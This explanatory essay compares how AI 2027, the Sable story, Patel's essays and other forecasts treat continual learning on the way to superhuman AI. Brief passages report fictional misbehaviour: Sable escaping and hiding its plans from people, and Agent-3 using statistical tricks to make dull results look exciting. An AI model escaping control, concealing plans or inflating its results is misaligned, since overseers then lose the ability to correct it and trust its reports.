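*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how its AI learns, unlike the models built by some of the same people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. In January 2027, OpenBrain begins updating its best model's weights every day. The big gain in learning efficiency comes around September, after AI has taken over coding and much of AI research. Continual learning therefore develops on the way to superintelligence. The numerical forecast published alongside the scenario has no term for continual learning.

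### How OpenBrain's models learn

| Date in the story | System | How it learns | Algorithmic progress compared with human researchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Frequent new versions and partial retraining | 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | New weights every day | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Training on its own best efforts, plus shared memory banks | 4 times |
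| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Near-continuous reinforcement learning | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Online training, partly on real research | 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | One memory bank for all copies | Not given |

The last column covers only better algorithms. Overall AI progress speeds up about half as much, because half of it comes from more computing power.

*AI 2027* says that "finishes training" is already a bit of a misnomer for Agent-1, because OpenBrain keeps retraining the model to patch its weaknesses. If Agent-1 is poor at an obscure programming language, engineers generate practice data in that language. They also write a curriculum to teach it to use Slack. In both cases, people notice the weakness and design the training to fix it. Agent-1 is like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management, and it does badly at video games it hasn't played before.

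Agent-2 trains almost continuously on games, coding problems and research tasks. Its weights are updated every day by training on data that the previous day's version produced. AI 2027 describes this as effectively "online learning". OpenBrain also spends about $4 billion a year on people who record themselves solving long tasks. By March, three datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights.

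These updates last, so they meet the first condition for continual learning. But they need enormous amounts of data, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how Agent-2 avoids forgetting old skills. Most of the data also comes from exercises, since OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. In the new analyst's job, Agent-2 would learn a client's odd accounting codes overnight only if someone had turned the mistake into training data. Its daily retraining is much the same process as the monthly retraining that nathom refused to call continual learning.

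In March, researchers find a more efficient way for the model to learn from solved tasks, called iterated distillation and amplification. They first give the model more time, extra tools or help from other copies of itself, so it produces better work than it could quickly and alone. They keep the best attempts, train the model to reach the same results with less computation, and repeat the process with the improved model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go in a similar way. The method depends on reliably judging which attempts are best. In the story, models have become good enough at judging subjective work that researchers can use the method beyond mathematics and code.

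Agent-3 also has a new kind of memory, which stores bundles of numbers instead of written notes. A word fragment carries about 17 bits of information, while the numbers in a model's internal state can carry more than a thousand times as much. Some memory banks last for a single task, and others serve all the agents working for one person or company, or doing one type of job. This is the closest the story comes to an analyst's six months of experience, because a company's memory bank might preserve things that are hard to write down, such as a sense of which figures look wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues believed that no leading company had yet put this design into its best models, probably because it made training less efficient. They expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027.

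In a later reply to Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo summarised the sequence as an inelegant method in early 2027, then a better one by midyear. The inelegant method is clearly Agent-2's daily updates. AI 2027 doesn't identify the better one, but it could be the March discoveries or the near-continuous reinforcement learning that OpenBrain adopts in June instead of starting new giant training runs.

### From one learner to a collective

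Agent-4 narrows the gap between human and AI learning, but it still uses about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skill. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an analyst's brain performs about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the thousand hours worked over six months. Agent-4 would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4's training run. At the speed implied by the scenario, OpenBrain's computers could perform that much computation in about 11 minutes. Repeating it separately for a million workers would take roughly 20 years, so Agent-4's copies would have to share much of what they learn.

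AI 2027 treats Agent-4 as a collective, and OpenBrain's staff use the name for the whole group. Its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, so each week amounts to a year for the group. OpenBrain trains giant virtual corporations of copies on long projects. Most of these projects are simulations, but some are real AI research, so Agent-4 learns partly from its own work. In two months the collective goes through about a decade of its own history, in which ideas spread and change.

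Agent-5 goes further and learns continually by almost any definition. Its 400,000 copies share a global memory bank, and it can quickly teach itself subjects that OpenBrain never trained it on. By December it is advising senior officials, and within a few months it will know everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government.

### Whether the story names continual learning

When critics, including the essayist Yarrow, said that short timelines ignored continual learning, one online commenter replied that *AI 2027* names it as the major breakthrough required. Yarrow searched the scenario's website for "continual learning" and found nothing. The commenter answered that the scenario calls it "online learning".

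The commenter is right that the idea is in the scenario, whose January 2027 chapter is titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". But AI 2027 presents daily updates as an extension of ordinary training and uses the word "breakthroughs" only for the March discoveries. It also doesn't describe later events as depending on the daily updates. Just before Agent-2 takes over from Agent-1, the latest version of Agent-1 is already doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with a tripling under Agent-2.

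Alexander has said that data efficiency comes later in the scenario, as a result of the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder in March, six months before Agent-4 narrows the efficiency gap. OpenBrain therefore achieves superhuman coding without efficient learning, by retraining frequently and using vast amounts of data. Human-like learning is in place by the time AI becomes superintelligent.

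### What the timelines forecast leaves out

The story isn't the output of a model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast came fairly late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later.

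*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for each human engineer, each working 30 times as fast. The forecast used two methods, which the AI Futures Model has since replaced.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until AI can handle long enough tasks, then adjusts for cost, speed and how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. It has no input for learning on the job, but part of the required horizon reflects something similar. Lifland thought an AI would need to handle real-world tasks that take the best people six months. For METR's tasks, Lifland raised this to ten years, partly because METR had timed people who were new to the code and because real work provides less feedback.

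That adjustment makes the required horizon 20 times longer, which takes 4.3 more doublings. At Lifland's starting rate of 4.5 months per doubling, this adds about 19 months if every doubling takes equally long, but only about five months if each takes 10% less time than the last. Both figures leave out AI's help with research, and only part of each delay comes from unfamiliarity with the code.

The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, considered an extreme version of the second case. On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, so raising the requirement from ten years to a trillion years would add only about eight months. titotal also doubted that long tasks get progressively easier. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week's job, but a year's job may need someone with years of experience. This objection applies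 directly to an AI that doesn't learn from its work. The forecast partly accounts for the objection, since Lifland gave the accelerating curve only a 45% chance.

Lifland preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the point when AI reaches roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and real work. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates.

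| Gap | Lifland, months | Jurkovic, months | FutureSearch, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These median estimates assume the 2024 pace of progress, so AI's help with research would shorten them. None of the gaps represents continual learning. The closest is specialised company work, which an engineer would learn on the job. Jurkovic estimated less than two weeks for this gap, reasoning that fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks is usually easy. The estimate assumes that fine-tuning can substitute for continual learning, which may be reasonable for AI companies because they can retrain their own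 models whenever they like.

The gaps for complex codebases and for everything else could also include some of the missing learning, since RE-Bench tasks don't require familiarity with a large codebase. If these two gaps and the one for specialised work consisted entirely of learning on the job, it would account for about 10 months in Lifland's estimates, 6 in Jurkovic's and 28 in FutureSearch's, but the true share is probably much smaller. FutureSearch mentioned that AI would need memory to track what an organisation's many stakeholders want, but gave no separate figure for it.

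A contributor to *Comments on AI 2027* argued that forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people discover more gaps once AI closes the listed ones. A respondent accepted the warning but said that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real work. The "everything else" row is meant to cover such surprises, but its estimate is in months, and a missing method of learning could take years to find.

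FutureSearch's final forecast was about a year later than its model's. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, it attributed the difference mainly to government intervention or geopolitical trouble, setbacks at the leading companies, and the chance that they would not fully prioritise superhuman coding. Continual learning was not among the main reasons.

### The circularity objection

In AI 2027, AI does much of the research that makes later AI learn efficiently. Yarrow (2025) argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that this is impossible, because researchers keep meeting new situations and handle them by learning from very few examples. In Yarrow's view, an AI that can't learn this way can't do research, so it can't discover how to make AI that does. Yarrow concludes that automating research can't bring forward the date of general intelligence, since an AI able to do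 research would already be close to it.

Yarrow's main example is AlphaStar, which reached the top league of *StarCraft II*. Yarrow estimates that it needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a human professional. Some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned to beat it, while it never learned from them. Yarrow expects the same to happen to a model with frozen weights wherever the task keeps changing.

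Continual learning is only part of this objection. Yarrow argued that even if AI could learn continually, it would still learn too slowly and generalise too poorly, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2034 well below 1 in 5,000. That estimate is far too confident, since it leaves almost no room for an unexpected discovery or an error in the argument. A forecaster whose median was about 25 years away made a similar criticism in the comments.

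Patel raised the same problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He compared the plan, in which millions of automated researchers would solve learning from experience, to a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make up the loss in volume.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps retraining its models and people do what the models can't, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a plan in which AI must do all the research before it can learn. In January, every researcher manages a team of AIs. In March, people still choose most of the research directions because judgement about research is hard to train. Even in June, removing the human researchers would slow progress by half. An AI can write and run experiments on learning algorithms without being a good learner itself, just as a model that would misread a client's accounting codes can still build the client's spreadsheet.

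METR's findings at Anthropic support this reply, though they don't show that AI can supply the central idea for a new learning method.

To defend the objection, a sceptic would have to identify a part of the search for better learning that AIs can't pick up through retraining and that people can't do fast enough themselves. Research taste is the best candidate. The scenario assumes that training gives Agent-2 the taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist, but one critic doubted it would reach even that level.

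Defenders of the scenario have to show that training can produce such taste. To train it, OpenBrain gives a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips and a set of research challenges, then scores how impressive the results are. This works only if the scores reward good research rather than research that merely looks good. The scenario gives a reason to doubt that they do, because Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting.

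### How much research the story allows

The dispute also depends on how hard it is to discover efficient learning. The speed-ups in the story add up to about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress at OpenBrain between January and the end of August 2027. The table below shows when OpenBrain would find a new learning method under different assumptions, counting from January 2027.

| Ordinary research still needed | With the story's speed-ups | If the speed-up stays at fourfold from March | With no speed-up |
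|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | August 2027 | April 2028 | January 2032 |
| 10 years | October 2027 | July 2029 | January 2037 |

The middle column represents a milder form of the circularity objection, in which AI takes over coding but can't replace researchers' judgement until it gets better at learning. The loop then slows but continues, and the delay is about eight months or just under two years. A longer delay requires a harder problem, slower experiments or much less help from AI.

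### How the scenario has held up

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They thought the early-2026 chapter on automated coding had held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China pools its companies' AI research, seemed less accurate. Their largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become as a public issue. They had also overestimated how much AI was already helping with research when the scenario began, which made growth in its contribution look especially slow by comparison.

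A score for pace can't show whether the scenario is right about learning, because AI could reach the same benchmark results with daily updates or with better notes. The daily updates also weren't due by August, since the scenario places them 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, they would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027. The full range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March to October 2027.

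The frequent retraining that the scenario predicts already happens at Cursor, which updates its coding model every few hours using real users' reactions. Because it trains on these reactions, the model learns from use more directly than Agent-2 does. No leading laboratory has announced anything similar for its main models.

OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 or tell the public what it can do. A real company could likewise be updating a model daily without outsiders knowing, but the effect on research would be easier to detect. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, which by the story's arithmetic speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was similar, at about twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI. If that is right, and Anthropic hasn't been secretly updating an internal model, then AI without daily updates has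 helped its researchers about as much as Agent-2 helps OpenBrain's.

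## Other scenarios of advanced AI

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over most AI research before it learns as efficiently as people do. By contrast, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fictional AI called Sable learns continually from the start. Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might resemble the brain, expects systems that never stop learning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that very long inputs could do much of what continual learning would do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international deal that delays superintelligence. Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay from the DeepMind Institute, begins after AI has reached human level.

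| Account | Date | How the AI learns | If continual learning never came | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No year | Sable has a lasting memory from the start | Sable would need notes for plans that take months | Arrives on the way |
| Byrnes | No year | Training and use are one process | This kind of AI would not exist | Required |
| Aschenbrenner | Human-level AI by about 2027 | It reads the company's files and messages | The date would stand if reading is enough | Worked around |
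| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence in 2040, or 2030 without a deal | It can do nearly all paid work by the mid-2030s | Superintelligence might not follow when the deal allows it | Arrives on the way |
| Genewein | No year | It can already learn continually when it reaches human level | Human-level AI would not come, but today's AI would still get much cheaper | Required |

### Sable's memory

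In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a company called Galvanic builds Sable, an AI that differs from today's models in two main ways. It performs better the more machines it runs on, and it has a more humanlike long-term memory, so "it can learn, and remember what it has learned". Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how the memory works or how long Galvanic took to develop it.

In the story, Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematics problems overnight, using 200,000 chips for 16 hours. A model might do this without continual learning if it could keep all its work in its input. Sable's months of secret work after it escapes are harder to explain without a lasting memory, because it has to build on what it has already tried. It could keep notes, as Claude models do, but people would then be more likely to find and read its plans.

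The change would not affect the book's main argument, which applies to any AI that companies build with methods like today's and that is far more capable than people, whether or not it resembles Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which is easy even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Sable's story is one possible path, and they give no year for it.

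"Arrives on the way" is the best label for the Sable scenario, because a company develops the memory in the ordinary course of business and the memory isn't presented as a precondition for disaster. But the story begins after the memory has been invented, so a reader who thinks continual learning is 30 years away could accept everything else in it and still expect nothing like Sable before the 2050s.

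### AI built like a brain

Byrnes argues that about 90% of the human brain starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything from experience. The other 10% is built in, steers the learning, and supplies instincts and drives, such as the curiosity that helps babies learn quickly. Byrnes thinks it is well over 50% likely that people will eventually build AI on the same broad plan.

A brain-like AI's whole lifetime would be a single training run. Developers would have no reason to freeze its weights before release, because it would learn a client's odd accounting codes by the same process that taught it arithmetic. People need decades to become experts, but Byrnes thinks AI could be much faster. If it needed 20 years' worth of experience and could absorb it at 50 times human speed, training would take about five months. However, it could not speed up experience that depends on other people's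 schedules.

This kind of AI could not exist without continual learning. Current trends give little help in predicting when it might arrive, because METR's time horizon measures language models, and a different kind of system could appear while that horizon was still rising or years after it had levelled off. There might also be little warning. Byrnes has argued that it may not take much more research to get from the first versions that look impressive to superintelligence.

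How much of the brain learns from scratch is an open question that neuroscientists haven't paid much attention to. The progress of language models is a bigger problem for using Byrnes's view to forecast dates. Language models with frozen weights already do a good deal of the work of AI research, so they could automate most of it before anyone builds a brain-like system. That would be compatible with Byrnes's estimate, which is about whether brain-like AI will ever exist, and the automated researchers might invent it. But then continual learning would not be required for earlier milestones such as the Automated Coder.

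### The drop-in remote worker

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had arrived five minutes ago and had not yet read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. It proposed giving the model all that background in a very long input. With longer reasoning and the ability to use a computer as well, the model would become a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn its way around and work on projects on its own for weeks. Aschenbrenner thought human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade.

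Some evidence suggested that long inputs could teach a model something new. Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book and a word list in its input. But this depended on a linguist having written the grammar book. Nobody has written a comparable guide to a client's accounts, and an analyst who knows which figures to distrust may never have put that knowledge into words.

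Aschenbrenner treated sample efficiency as a separate problem. He compared ordinary training to skimming a textbook once, whereas a student stops to think, tries the exercises and learns from mistakes. He expected AI companies to find ways for models to study more like the student, so in his scenario this part of learning "arrives on the way", while learning a particular job is "worked around".

A company could also introduce one automated AI researcher to its work and then copy it, which makes a slow introduction much more practical. If preparing one researcher takes a month, a thousand copies can start the next day with the same knowledge. Copying helps less in jobs where each copy has a different client.

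The forecast has held up well. Models now reason at length, use computers and read large codebases. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Companies also rely heavily on notes that the model writes for itself, a better workaround than lengthening the input. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work suggest that the all-purpose remote worker is further behind.

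### A date set by governments

*AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is mainly a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. The group estimates that it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

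In this scenario, superintelligence arrives once developers can build it and the deal allows it. Developers are forecast to be ready in 2030, but the deal doesn't allow it until 2040. If continual learning turned out to be necessary and took six years longer than forecast, developers would be ready in 2036 and superintelligence would still arrive in 2040. Only a delay of more than ten years would change the date.

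A shorter delay could still affect the politics. In the scenario, the deal comes a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If it came seven years before instead, the plan would have more room for error, but the two governments might also feel less pressure to sign.

In this scenario, AI learns most human jobs despite the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would by then be doing many jobs that take people months or years to learn. Developers might achieve this by retraining models for each occupation and giving them notes on the details of each workplace. The prediction would be more plausible if AI could learn on the job, especially at small employers that can't pay for their own training runs. If neither method worked well enough, many more people would still have jobs, regardless of when superintelligence arrived.

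Other forecasts by the same writers suggest which of these they expect. Kokotajlo thinks automated research will soon lead to better ways of learning. On that view, continual learning "arrives on the way" to superintelligence in 2030, and the deal leaves another ten years to find it. The plan also makes all AI research public, so a company that discovered a better method would share it with dozens of competitors.

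### Neither scaling nor a new paradigm

Genewein describes four routes from human-level AI, or AGI, to superintelligence: larger models with more data, a change of technological paradigm, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a longer report by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the same four routes. It places continual learning between the first two and calls it an "evolution" of the current paradigm.

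Genewein and colleagues define the current paradigm as training a large model on human data, fine-tuning it and then freezing its weights. In use, the model can also reason for longer, look things up and use other software. They see fairly broad agreement that this won't be enough for AGI. The missing abilities they list include continual learning, nearly unlimited context and sound decision-making in interactive settings. They count these as evolutions of the current paradigm because many researchers are already working on them with the most advanced models. A paradigm shift would be more drastic, such as a completely new architecture, and they consider its effects almost impossible to forecast.

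They say that AGI will require some of these evolutions, without specifying which. But they also expect an AGI-level system to keep gaining competence from its interactions without catastrophic forgetting. So continual learning is "required" for AGI in their account, though they expect fairly ordinary research to produce it.

That expectation may be too optimistic. Many people can work on a problem because they think it is important without being close to solving it. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s, and one of the two papers that Genewein and colleagues cite on the subject is from 2017. Byrnes associates continual learning with a different paradigm. Both views could be partly right if developers can adapt language models to learn a fair amount from their work but need a new design to match the way people learn.

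The scaling route includes a partial substitute for continual learning. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could replace it with data from AI systems' simulated and real interactions. Future models would then learn from what earlier ones did, through periodic retraining on a larger scale.

If continual learning never came, the routes from AGI to superintelligence would have no starting point, but one of the report's main economic predictions would still stand. Genewein and colleagues call it cognitive industrialization. The work that today's AI can do becomes cheap and widely available, even if the best models gain few new abilities. Computing power per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year, and more efficient algorithms cut the computation needed to run a given task about threefold. Together these reduce the cost by a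 factor of at least four a year. After n years, a task that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost

$1 billion ÷ 4ⁿ

That is about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. An AI analyst that kept misreading the same accounting codes would become so cheap that companies could afford to have other copies check its work. Genewein and colleagues expect any tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks for the economy. If those tasks depended on long experience, companies would have an even stronger reason to fund research on continual learning.

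### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing a scenario requires putting events in order, which makes gaps easier to see than in a general argument. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, argues that a proposal is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it as a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. A reader can also go through a scenario period by period to check how its AI learns. If Sable carries out a plan over several months, it must have some way of remembering what it did in the first month.

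A scenario presents a sequence of events without giving a probability for each one. If a scenario has six turning points, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones happened, every step seems reasonable, but the whole scenario has only about a 26% chance of coming true (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Adding detail lowers that chance further, although it often makes the scenario more convincing. AI 2027 has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises.

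The order of events in a story also doesn't show which events depend on each other. Sable has its memory before it escapes, but that doesn't mean an AI without such a memory couldn't escape. To conclude that, readers need an argument from outside the story, like the one Byrnes makes about the brain.

Two of the five accounts here treat continual learning as required, but that doesn't make the chance that it is required 40%. The accounts have different purposes, and some share authors. Four of the six people who wrote *AI 2040* also wrote AI 2027. To get a date from Sable's story, a reader would have to estimate when a company could build Sable's memory and how likely it is that an AI could do the same things without it.

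## Dwarkesh Patel's forecast and the replies to it

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, has made the best-known argument that advanced AI requires continual learning. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person. Kokotajlo replied that automated research would bring this forward to 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, also expected radical change around 2032, but thought AI would automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people. In November 2026 Patel moved much closer to both views. He still says AI lacks basic learning abilities, but he now expects automated research to produce them.

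| When | Forecaster | Forecast | Treatment of continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds of humanlike learning on the job by 2032 | Required |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Arrives on the way |
| June 2025 | Greenblatt | Radical change around 2032 | Worked around, at least for AI research |
| December 2025 | Patel | Human-level continual learning 5 to 10 years after the early versions | Required |
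| August 2026 | Greenblatt | AI research automated around 2031, AI better than people at every job around 2033 | Worked around for research, then arrives on the way |
| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Arrives on the way |

### Why five out of ten wasn't enough

Patel's view came from trying to use AI in his own business. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A new employee might start at that level too, but would improve with general feedback, which Patel had no way to give a model.

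Models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote those paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his style.

Patel doubted that notes could fix this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never played either. Even with better instructions, no student would learn to play this way. Patel had a similar problem with Claude Code, which summarises long sessions to save space. It would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

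The analogy works best for skills a model lacks and for knowledge that is hard to write down. A model that already writes well may only need a note about what a client likes.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had argued on the podcast that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even without further progress, by collecting data on each job. Mowshowitz also disagreed with Patel, arguing in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that people would build around what the models can do rather than give up because AI didn't fit neatly into a human job. For example, an accounting firm could make its clients submit figures in a standard format, which would reduce the need for experience with each client's odd codes, though a firm can't standardise everything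 its clients do.

### Taxes by 2028, learning by 2032

Patel forecast dates for two milestones, giving each a 50% chance of being reached by its date. One was that by 2028, AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority.

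This milestone, reliable tax preparation, doesn't require continual learning. Patel's doubts were about computer use, since an AI might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and developers had little recorded computer use to train on. He compared AI's computer use to GPT-2's command of language. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so by that comparison reliable tax preparation would be a few years away.

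Patel's 2032 milestone requires continual learning by definition, because AI would have to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand Patel's preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. Patel couldn't see an obvious way to add this ability to language models. He chose 2032 largely because seven years is a long time in AI, and GPT-1 was only seven years old at the time. The date is therefore a guess about how long it will take to invent continual learning and isn't extrapolated from a trend.

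Patel considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible, but also thought the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, which can't continue far beyond 2030. If AI hadn't reached human level by then, he expected the chance of it doing so in any given year to fall sharply.

Patel was cautious about the next few years but expected enormous consequences once AI could learn on the job. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, each learning its own job, and the developer could combine what they learned. One AI would then be learning almost every job at once, and might in effect become a superintelligence even without better algorithms. He expected some warning, because companies would release a flawed early version first.

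### Kokotajlo's earlier date

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of this. His median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, with a superhuman coder early that year, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. He saw continual learning as their only serious disagreement. He argued that once AI had automated coding and then the rest of AI research, an invention that would otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028. That would require research to go roughly five times faster.

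His median had been 2027 when he was writing AI 2027. In a further reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he attributed the later date to improvements to the timelines model, the possibility that METR's trend was only exponential, and slightly disappointing progress in AI agents. He didn't mention new doubts about learning.

Kokotajlo's argument depends on Patel's date being about right for human researchers. Another reader objected that continual learning might need new ideas and a new architecture, and could take decades however many people worked on it. If it were 30 years away, a fivefold acceleration would still leave it six years away. Kokotajlo also assumes that AI can automate research before it learns well, an assumption Patel rejected six months later.

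### A difference of degree

Greenblatt accepted that learning on the job is very useful and that companies couldn't automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought reinforcement learning was quite similar to the way people learn, whereas Patel had described the two as nothing alike. A person at work notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. An AI could do the same by updating its weights in response to feedback and its own assessment of the result.

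In Greenblatt's view, current AI does this badly for two reasons: it isn't good at judging its own work, particularly when training rewards it for judging that work favourably, and it learns little from each attempt. Both abilities come in degrees and were improving, so Greenblatt saw no need for a completely different kind of learning.

Greenblatt also thought Patel had generalised too much from podcasting. A little fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could probably have handled Patel's tasks, but nobody had made that easy for customers. In software engineering, AI in mid-2025 couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, mainly because it got confused or was a poor agent. A person gains little experience in three hours on an unfamiliar task, so that shortfall isn't good evidence that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle.

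Like Kokotajlo, Greenblatt expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with more data and computation. He therefore thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn from as little data as the best people do.

The argument for that order comes from a comparison of computing power. Greenblatt put a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little below the figure Cotra used, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon. If an AI needs k times as much computation as a brain to learn the same thing, one training run pays for this many lifetimes of learning:

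10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³ × k)

| k, computation relative to a brain | Lifetimes of learning in one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 3,300 |
| 100 | About 33 |
| 4,000, the figure for Agent-4 in AI 2027 | About 0.8 |

An AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation could study for thousands of lifetimes in one training run, although GPT-3's run used only about one lifetime's worth of computation. Greenblatt concluded that such an AI would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. If AI is to pass through a stage where it is roughly as good as human researchers, it must at that stage either still learn less from each example than they do or use much more computation to learn as much.

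This is a good reason to doubt that fully humanlike learning will come before automated research. It also weakens Patel's claim that an AI able to learn on the job would quickly become superintelligent. Greenblatt pointed out that this might not happen if learning took a lot of computation.

The calculation covers only computing power, though, and more of that can't make a client's month-end figures arrive any sooner.

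### Patel's doubts in December 2025

In his next essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel moved further from Kokotajlo's views. Like Millidge, he took companies' heavy spending on training environments, such as those that teach models to use Excel, as a sign that human-level AI wasn't close.

Patel agreed with the reply that teaching a skill to a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it, but only for common tools. He thought most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. At a dinner, a biologist told him about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

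That is a strong objection to automating the biologist's whole job through special training, but it is weaker evidence about timing. A company that expected to solve continual learning in three years would still want to sell models with Excel skills in the meantime. It might also be building the environments mainly to automate AI research, though Patel noted that PowerPoint skills wouldn't help much with that.

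In December Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. By 2030 he expected AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a lot of progress on learning, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He expected true human-level AI within a decade or two.

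Patel had also become less sure that continual learning would lead to sudden superintelligence. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. If an important problem comes up in one consulting project in 10,000 and each copy does one project, a thousand copies have about a 10% chance of meeting the problem, and 50,000 copies have more than a 99% chance. Further copies add little knowledge of this problem, although there may be many rarer ones. More copies also don't help with what is peculiar to one client. Patel expected rivals to work out how an early system learned and soon copy it, so he didn't expect the first company to pull far ahead.

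He disagreed most strongly with the plan to have automated researchers solve learning. He called it "super implausible" that an AI without the basic learning abilities of a child could find an algorithm that people had failed to find for most of a century.

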